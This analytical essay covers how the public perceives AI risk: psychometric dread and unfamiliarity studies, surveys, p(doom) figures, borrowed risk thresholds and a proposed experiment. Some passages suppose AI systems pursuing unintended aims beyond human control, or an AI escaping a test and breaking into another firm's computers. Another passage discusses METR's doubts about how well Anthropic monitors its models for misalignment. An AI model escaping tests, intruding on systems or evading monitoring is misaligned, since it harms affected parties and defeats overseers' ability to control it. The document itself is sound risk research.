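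Any effect on acceptance may well be small, too. People who distrust a regulator's estimate of deaths have no obvious reason to trust the weights it gives to dread and unfamiliarity, and an index gives them more numbers to dispute. Lathrop doubts that fairness belongs in a formula, because the people affected may have to bargain over it.

A broader measure could still have helped the gas company at Oxnard. If the company had considered the size of the worst accident as well as its probability, it could have foreseen opposition and looked for a remote site from the start.

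## How people perceive the risks of AI

To add dread, control and unfamiliarity to a measure of AI risk, an analyst would need to know how people rate AI on those qualities. Researchers have often surveyed the public about AI, but have mostly asked how worried people are, or how likely and harmful various outcomes would be. Some writers rely on theory instead. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, but takes this description from earlier work on risk perception. It also sorts 5,255 American adults into four groups by their concerns about AI, with 29% in a group labelled "Extreme Alarm".

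### AI as several hazards

"AI" refers to several hazards, which is part of the difficulty. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar and mostly voluntary hazard. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day and about half never use them. People use them mainly to look things up and for work, though Pew also found that one in ten uses them for emotional support. A user who gets bad advice can check it or close the window, and the harm usually falls on one person at a time.

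Loss of control to advanced AI is a very different hazard. Systems more capable than people would pursue aims that nobody chose, nobody could stop them, and the result could be human extinction. This has never happened, so no one has experience of it. Nobody could opt out by declining to use the technology, and everyone could die at once. In principle, the hazard belongs at the bad end of almost every scale in the 1978 questionnaire.

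Other AI hazards fall in between. Job applicants do not choose the risk that a computer program will reject them, but this risk is not catastrophic and is no longer very new.

These descriptions come from applying the scales' definitions, so the public's ratings could differ. They still show why a survey that asks only about "AI" is hard to interpret. One respondent may be thinking of homework and another of extinction, and the average of their ratings would describe neither hazard.

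### Familiar tools with unfamiliar risks

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) used the classic scales in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025, they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. Each worker rated seven digital hazards for overall risk and on nine further seven-point scales. The researchers averaged five of these scales into a dread score, covering how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people are exposed, and how terrifying, fatal and involuntary the risk is. The other four, on delay, newness, and how well workers and experts know the risk, made up an unfamiliarity score.

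| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (fraudulent messages) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

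Generative AI was clearly the least familiar of the seven hazards. The researchers defined it for the workers as AI that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. The workers were therefore rating the risks of everyday tools rather than the risk of losing control of AI. People can know a tool well and still think its risks are new and poorly understood.

Generative AI seemed unfamiliar even to workers who had experience with computers. The researchers sorted the workers into four groups according to how similar their ratings were. In one group of 37 people, 29 of whom worked in IT, the average unfamiliarity score was about 2 for phishing and malware but 4.07 for generative AI.

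Carbone and colleagues also describe generative AI as high in dread, which is less convincing. Its dread score ranked fourth of the seven, a third of a point below that of malware. The score also averages five different qualities, so a technology that hundreds of millions of people use could score high for the number exposed, low for fatality, and moderate for dread overall, even if hardly anyone found it terrifying.

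Only browsing the internet had a lower rating for overall risk than generative AI, so unfamiliarity did not make generative AI seem riskier. Among the people rating generative AI, unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−.05), whereas dread had a correlation of .47, the highest among the seven hazards. That is about twice the correlation that Slovic and colleagues found between dread and risk among people judging nuclear power. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because careless answers affect an average of five scales less than a single scale.

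### AI beside nuclear power

In at least one study, people rated AI and nuclear power on the same scales. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including these two and vaccination. About 1,500 people rated how risky the sources were, and another 2,360 rated them on nine scales very close to those of 1978.

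The data are a poor guide to how AI and nuclear power compare now. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot like it. Participants also saw only the words "artificial intelligence", so their ratings don't show whether they were thinking of chatbots or of loss of control. The researchers wanted to predict risk ratings from the way people use words, so their article does not compare AI with nuclear power.

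The nine scales together predicted about 82% of the variation in average risk ratings. With so many hazards, a few odd items are less likely to have decided this result than in the early studies. If researchers collected the nine ratings for loss of control over AI, they could therefore make a good guess at how risky people on average would consider it.

The dread factor reappeared, but the unknown factor only partly did. How new a risk was and how unknown it was to the people exposed were related to the main, dread-like factor at least as closely as to the second one. Scoring the unfamiliarity of AI separately may therefore be less informative than we would expect from the usual two-factor model.

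### What experts and the public expect

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covered many more uses and effects of AI, with 71 short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The participants, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI (most of them in Germany), each saw a random 15. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

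The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, so a risk of 34.7 is a rating and not a 35% chance of harm:

| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit, although even they rated the scenarios as slightly bad overall. Brauner and colleagues then used regression to work out how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit when judging overall value:

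public: value = −3.6 − (0.361 × risk) + (0.703 × benefit)

experts: value = −10.1 − (0.195 × risk) + (0.623 × benefit)

The public is more negative about AI than the experts because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit. They also weigh risk differently. The public gave it about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. But applying the experts' equation to the public's ratings of risk and benefit gives an overall value of −20.1, almost exactly the value the public gave. The experts' smaller weight on risk makes little difference because their equation starts from a lower value.

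Perceived risk and benefit were more strongly negatively correlated among the public (−.64) than among the experts (−.30). The affect heuristic predicts this difference if laypeople rely more than experts on an overall feeling about AI, but the difference could also mean that laypeople know less about any particular use.

Members of the public thought most AI developments were less likely than experts did, but they thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it. Their higher ratings for these outcomes therefore can't be explained by a tendency to expect more of AI in general.

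However, the experts are not a neutral standard. Brauner and colleagues found them through their own contacts and public email addresses, and people who choose to work on AI may be unusually hopeful about it. The researchers cite the psychometric method as their model but did not ask about dread, control or newness, so their study does not show which qualities of AI lead the public to see more risk than these academics do.

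### Extinction and present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

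Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, it did not fall at all. This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not greatly distract people from present harms. Years of coverage could have a different effect, and so could competition for politicians' time.

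In every group of the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact, even though human extinction would kill about eight billion people. This is probably because of the scale, since someone who has already given mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 can give extinction at most two points more. Multiplying these likelihood and impact ratings would therefore not approximate expected fatalities.

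People also worry more about some other risks than about extinction. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 American adults that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, followed by job losses. Superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at almost everything) and handing over more and more control to AI ranked lower, but both averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Only the possibility that AI itself might suffer averaged below 2.

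People who worried about one AI problem tended to worry about the others, and one factor accounted for about half of the variation in the 16 ratings. This does not mean that people see AI as a single hazard, because the analysis compared people with one another, whereas the classic studies compared hazards. If everyone rated scams exactly one point higher than superintelligence, the two ratings would correlate perfectly even though everyone distinguished between them.

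About 55% of participants also expressed high concern about the effects of AI on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. People who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than the rest.

A rating of how concerned someone is about AI doesn't show why they are concerned. Two people may be equally worried, one about scams because they are common and the other about superintelligence because it could be catastrophic. Such ratings still help predict political opinion. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that Americans who saw more risk in AI in 2023 were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems.

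Some evidence suggests that laypeople connect everyday hazards with catastrophic ones. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how American voters and experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers from AI. Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to expect political and economic harm, and those who expected such harm tended to expect catastrophe. The experts' ratings of these dangers were more independent of one another. If people connect the hazards, their experience with chatbots could affect how much they fear losing control of AI.

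### Everyday use and dread

Familiarity with AI might calm people. Through the affect heuristic, someone who finds a chatbot useful may also feel better about AI in general and so rate all its risks lower. But a chatbot that keeps improving could have the opposite effect by making superhuman AI seem closer.

So far, Americans have not become less concerned about AI as they have used it more. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026. The share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, according to the news site AInauten's summary of Pew's findings.

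This comparison can rule out only a large calming effect. The share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 percentage points. If half of these new users had been more concerned than excited, and using a chatbot changed half of those people's minds, national concern would have fallen by only 4 points. A few months of alarming news could easily have cancelled that out.

Young adults use chatbots more than Americans as a whole, and 66% of those under 30 had used them by February 2026. Yet 48% of this age group expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 40% of all adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports that their excitement about AI had also dropped by June. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, and that worry was not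 limited to people who avoid it. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain the public's attitude to AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement as more people took up AI, though a year is a short time for a new technology to become familiar. The strongest concern was that AI science would have unintended consequences.

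All these surveys measure general feelings about AI, and Pew's question is explicitly about daily life. None shows whether people who use chatbots dread loss of control any less. People can use chatbots and still have that dread. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes online posts in which people worry that embarrassing chats may never disappear, and others in which they fear that AI will wipe out humanity. One person wrote of being "genuinely terrified" after following what experts say about the risk. But people who post about their fears are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common such fears are.

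Even a large difference between users and non-users would be hard to interpret, because people who dread AI may avoid chatbots. A better test would give free chatbot access to randomly chosen people who have never used one, and later compare their ratings of loss of control with those of a group without access. If both groups also rated nuclear power, the experiment would provide the missing up-to-date comparison between it and AI.

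### The Harvard event

People can also become familiar with the argument that AI is dangerous, which is different from being familiar with AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour.

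About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of about 6 percentage points. The largest increases were among people who had heard little of the argument before:

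| Previous familiarity with the argument | People | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it.) One would expect this pattern if people were responding to new information, since those who already knew the argument had less to learn. The fall among self-described experts means very little, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

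Before the event, people who knew the argument well gave much the same probabilities of extinction as people who had barely heard of it, so there was no sign in this audience that familiarity with the idea had made it seem less likely. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a very alarming title, and people who had heard the argument and dismissed it probably didn't come. The audience's average starting estimate of about 50% therefore can't be taken as the view of the public or of Harvard.

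The setting may also explain part of the increase. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people who have just listened to an hour of discussion may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group. It also had no later survey, so the change could have faded within a week. Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence and priority, but not about dread, so someone who moved from 50% to 70% may have left more frightened or may only have found the argument better than expected.

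## How the public would receive a single AI risk number

People who sum up the danger of AI in one number usually give a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A company or regulator could instead publish the expected number of deaths per year, or set a risk threshold, the highest estimated risk it would accept from a system. The same belief about AI can sound much more alarming in one of these forms than in another.

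### What p(doom) leaves out

People give a p(doom) for different outcomes and different dates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, report estimates such as these:

| Whose estimate | What happens | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
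| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Specialists in threats to human survival (median, 2022) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI programs that make forecasts | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

The forecasting programs' figure implies much less than half the risk Hubinger estimates, because it covers a smaller disaster that AI could cause at any time up to 2050. Amodei's 25% may include outcomes that most people survive.

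People who give a single number for AI risk also rarely say how they assume the world will respond to the danger. Believing there is a 10% chance of extinction if nobody intervenes is very different from believing there is a 10% chance even with strict laws.

### Converting it to deaths

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 10% chance of extinction within ten years gives:

0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million expected deaths, or 82 million a year

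Measured by expected deaths, AI is more dangerous than everything else put together, at 82 million a year compared with about 60 million from all causes. But no year would have 82 million deaths from extinction, because on these figures there is a 10% chance that everybody dies and a 90% chance that extinction doesn't happen. The total also makes the estimate look more solid than it is, since it combines demographers' count of 8.2 billion people with one researcher's judgement that the risk is 10%.

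If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected deaths would be 8,200 a year, about as many as die on the world's roads in two and a half days. An official who compared only expected deaths would put road safety far ahead of AI. Many people would find that ranking absurd because AI could end the human race, even if they accepted the probability.

### Limits borrowed from aircraft and reactors

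Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider whether AI companies should set limits on risk like those in other dangerous industries. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They like that such limits address risk directly, but think nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, such as a limit on how much a model can help someone make a weapon, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

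Copying a number from another industry can go badly wrong. Aircraft designers aim for a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour that any particular failure will destroy the plane. Suppose a regulator applied the same limit to an AI system that runs all year, and the failure in question would kill everyone:

8,760 hours × 1 in a billion = about 1 in 114,000 a year

8.2 billion ÷ 114,000 = about 72,000 expected deaths a year

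The limit is strict for a plane because a crash kills a few hundred people at most. For AI, the regulator would also have to decide whether an hour means one copy of a model running for an hour or a million copies running at once.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors avoids the problem of hours because it limits each neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death to about 1 in 1.6 million. If everyone on Earth faced that risk from AI, about 5,100 deaths a year would be expected. But under the goal, 5,100 separate accidents and a tiny chance of extinction would be equally acceptable. The goal would also have to cover all AI systems together, because if regulators allowed each of 50 models a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction, expected deaths would be about 410,000 a year.

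Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups close to them have taken over decisions about acceptable harm that belong to the public, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. They blame talk of an arms race and of speculative extinction risks for making weak limits on risk seem reasonable. They want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the limits that already apply to such systems. That is a good answer for AI in a weapon or an aircraft, where an existing limit fits the possible harm, but somebody would still have to choose a limit for human extinction, because no existing one fits.

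### September 2026

Insiders had exchanged p(doom) estimates for years before one reached a mass audience. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him the next day, writing that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

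Axios reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon called the fear a hoax.

People can easily remember a probability but forget its deadline. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his 10% as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Shortening the period to about four years more than doubles the yearly risk. She had no reason to exaggerate the number, since she was arguing that people should ignore it.

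Axios suggests that researchers and the public understood the 10% figure differently. In a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because a passenger can refuse to board, but the lack of that choice makes the AI risk less acceptable, if anything.

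In the 1970s, supporters of the nuclear industry compared reactors with familiar risks to show how small the danger was, whereas the Boeing comparison with a familiar risk is meant to show that the danger from AI is large.

### What the polls can show

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That headline goes further than the poll, which asked how large the risk was, not whether people were terrified.

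Nobody can tell from these answers how much Hubinger's estimate changed people's minds. Other pollsters had asked about AI and extinction before, but in different words. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

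| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

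The ten-point difference between the first and third rows may not reflect a rise, though SmarterArticles concludes that the September events "did move the numbers". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could fairly call that a moderate risk without thinking extinction at all likely. The gap between the first and second rows is 26 points in the opposite direction, which shows how much the question and the sample can matter.

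The word "someday" also matters, because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. In an earlier YouGov survey, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. Someone with that outlook could think AI poses a high risk someday but none this decade.

A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out another ambiguity in questions about concern. People asked how concerned they are about extinction may take its probability into account, or may report only how terrible it would be.

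The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from March and got nearly the same answers, with 53% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers.

The answers a poll offers also affect how drastic the public seems. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The September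 polls are better evidence of broad support for slowing AI than of support for a halt.

People can believe that AI will probably cause human extinction without dreading it, and few seem to give the danger much priority. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and only about 2% both thought it was likely and named AI. Voters who thought extinction was likely therefore named AI only slightly more often (about 7%) than other voters did (about 5%). Perhaps those who thought it was likely felt they could do nothing about it, expected it long after their own lifetimes, or had barely considered their answer to the pollster.

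### A number without data

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of dying in a plane crash can be estimated from a century of safety records, but AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no agreed method for calculating the probability that it will. She adds that averaging many experts' baseless guesses produces another baseless number. In the 2022 survey, individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

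Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, improved it by having people make precise predictions with deadlines and then checking the results. Harford also complains that nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who called 10% "not unreasonable", said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Both writers are right that p(doom) is not a measurement. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either, but it had failure rates for pumps and valves and a published method, so reviewers could find its mistakes. No reviewer could do the same for Hubinger's 10%. But lack of data doesn't justify a low number any more than a high one, and someone who acts as if the chance were one in a million is also relying on a hunch.

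Harford's better argument is that an accurate probability may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses, stolen models or systems that resist being shut down.

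He also suggests a partial remedy. The forecasting programs in the table, part of a project involving Tetlock, also predict smaller disasters, down to those that kill a thousand people. People can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. Harford and Shendruk both worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, though the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this.

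### Why a warning is easier to believe than a reassurance

Promoters of nuclear power gave a worried public a low risk number in 1975, whereas a builder of AI gave a high one in 2026 to people who were already uneasy but mostly thinking about other things. Neither audience had much reason to trust the source. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

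These results are compatible, because a statement that could hurt the speaker's business is more convincing than one that helps it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, an AI company has a 30% chance of saying so. If it isn't, the company has only a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. After a warning, Bayes' theorem gives:

chance of serious danger = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.60

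Now suppose the company says the danger is small. It has a 90% chance of saying this if it is true, and a 60% chance of saying it even if it is false:

chance of serious danger = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14

The warning triples the outsider's estimate, while the reassurance lowers it by less than a third. These figures are invented, but a warning shifts the estimate more than a reassurance does whenever a company gains from seeming safe.

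A high risk number from an AI company is persuasive only to people who think the company would rather not have published it. Some people saw Hubinger's post as an attempt to make Anthropic's products look powerful shortly before the company sold shares to the public. If a company that gains from seeming dangerous had a 25% chance of raising a false alarm, its warning would raise an outsider's estimate only from 20% to 23%.

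Politics probably matters as well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap is still small compared with the divisions over many American issues, but a president who calls the danger a hoax could widen it. Kahan's theory would then fit AI better than it does now, and people on each side would judge a risk number by who was repeating it.

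### When a company calls its risk low

Anthropic also judged in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, who was talking about AI over the next ten years, including systems far more capable than today's. But a newspaper could truthfully report that Anthropic considers its AI low-risk and that one of its senior researchers thinks AI may well kill everyone, and few readers would notice that the two judgments cover different periods.

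METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

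A low risk estimate that depends on AI models being weak won't stay low as the models improve. An AI company may replace its best model within months, whereas a reactor remains the same machine between inspections. The public would need a new estimate for each new model, and would have to notice that the old one no longer applied.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. A company can have good reasons to keep such details private, since some could help attackers. But the omission gave outsiders who read the report carefully grounds for more confidence than the reviewers had. People who learn this are likely to discount the next report, even if its conclusion is correct.

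An independent reviewer is useful because it is less likely than the company to call a serious danger small. If the chance of that is 20% for the reviewer instead of 60%, an all-clear would lower the outsider's estimated probability of serious danger from 20% to about 5%. METR's doubts about the methods matter so much because if the methods can't reliably detect the danger, even an honest reviewer is more likely to miss it, and an all-clear would be less reassuring.

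### How people might react

The predictions in the table are inferences from research on other hazards and from the polls above, not findings about AI. The accident in the last column is a small one, such as an AI system getting out of a test and breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

| | A high number | A low number | A low number, then a small accident |
|---|---|---|---|
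| Dread | 5% and 20% cause similar alarm | Extinction is still frightening at one in a million | The accident makes the danger easier to picture |
| Lack of control | People want laws more than advice on protecting themselves | They ask who could stop the company | They want someone outside the company in charge |
| Unfamiliarity | Those who know least change their minds most | People have no experience to check it against | They take the accident as news about all advanced AI |
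| Distrust | Some hear a confession and others hear marketing | Most people discount it | They conclude that the company was careless or lying |

The predictions about distrust have the best support. Three-quarters of Americans already distrust the companies' leaders, and in Slovic's study of a nuclear plant, bad news affected trust much more than good news did. A company that had published a high number would have less to explain after an accident, because it had never claimed to be safe. The same accident should therefore increase concern more after a low number than after a high one, though the final level of concern could still be higher after the high number.

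The predictions about unfamiliarity depend on the small studies of signal value and on the Harvard audience, in which people who had heard little of the argument changed their estimates most. In the earlier YouGov survey, however, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This counts against the idea that only people unfamiliar with AI fear it, though it doesn't show that using AI causes concern, because frequent users may also read more about its dangers.

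The polling evidence on lack of control is suggestive at most. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many want the government to protect workers, though, so the result may partly reflect a general wish for the government to act.

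Dread is the most doubtful of the four. The people who paid little attention to the probability of an electric shock could at least imagine the shock, but extinction by AI may be too abstract to arouse much feeling. That would explain why so few of the voters who expect it treat it as a priority. If so, a high number would cause less alarm than its size suggests until some accident made the danger easier to imagine.

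September 2026 may have been an example of this. Harford wonders why Hubinger's post had such an effect when others had issued similar warnings for years, and suggests that an AI-powered break-in at the company Hugging Face had already unsettled people. The break-in came before the high number, so nobody can separate their effects.

### The case for a published limit

An optimist could reply that most of these problems come from letting companies estimate their own risks. People board planes without knowing the permitted rate of catastrophic failures, because someone other than the airline sets the rules and investigates crashes. If an independent body set a limit for AI and checked that companies met it, the public might trust the result without following the calculation.

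Americans seem to favour outside control of AI companies. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of the companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on AI risk. In Slovic's study, the only good news that greatly increased trust was that local people had gained the power to close the plant.

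People can want a standard without believing that a company has met it. Aviation regulators have evidence from millions of flights a year, but nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction by observation. If an inspector certified such a figure, the public would have to take the inspector's word for it, just as they would the company's.

A limit would be more convincing if people could see when a company breached it. A regulator could restrict what a model may do until its developer has certain safeguards, or cap how many times a year it may act without authorisation in tests and in use. The regulator could publish every breach and stop the system until the company fixed the cause. This would give the public a record to judge, although it would not prove that extinction was unlikely. Occasional shutdowns would also be evidence that the inspectors were independent.

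### Testing the predictions

Researchers could test much of this by randomly dividing about 6,400 people into eight groups of 800. Everyone would read about an invented AI company, so that nobody left with false beliefs about a real one. Two groups would receive each of these messages:

- No estimate of the risk.
- The company's estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years.
- The company's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance each year.
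- A limit of one in a million a year, which an independent regulator set and checks, with the power to shut the system down.

One group from each pair would then read that the company's AI had broken into another firm's computers without hurting anyone. Everyone would rate the chance of a catastrophe, how much they dreaded it, how much anyone could control it, how well experts understood it, and how much they trusted the company. They would also say how much the company should slow down. A month later, they would answer the same questions again.

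For each message, the effect of the accident is the average concern of the group that read about the accident minus the average concern of the group that didn't. If the predictions about distrust are right, the effect will be largest after the company's low estimate and smaller after the high one. If the optimist is right, it will also be smaller after the regulator's limit. With groups of 800, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two of these effects.

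The regulator's message combines independence with the power to shut the system down, so a second experiment would have to test them separately. It could also test the prediction about dread by giving different groups estimates of 1%, 5% and 20%. If dread makes people insensitive to probability, concern should hardly differ between the groups, unless people felt little dread to begin with. Their dread ratings would show whether that was the case. Repeating both experiments with a fictional reactor in place of the AI would show whether people treat the two technologies differently when the numbers are the same.

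Reading a short text is very different from living through a week of national debate about extinction. Pollsters could study the effect of such a week by asking the same people the same question every month, with a fixed deadline such as 2036. They would then have a recent baseline when the next warning or accident came.
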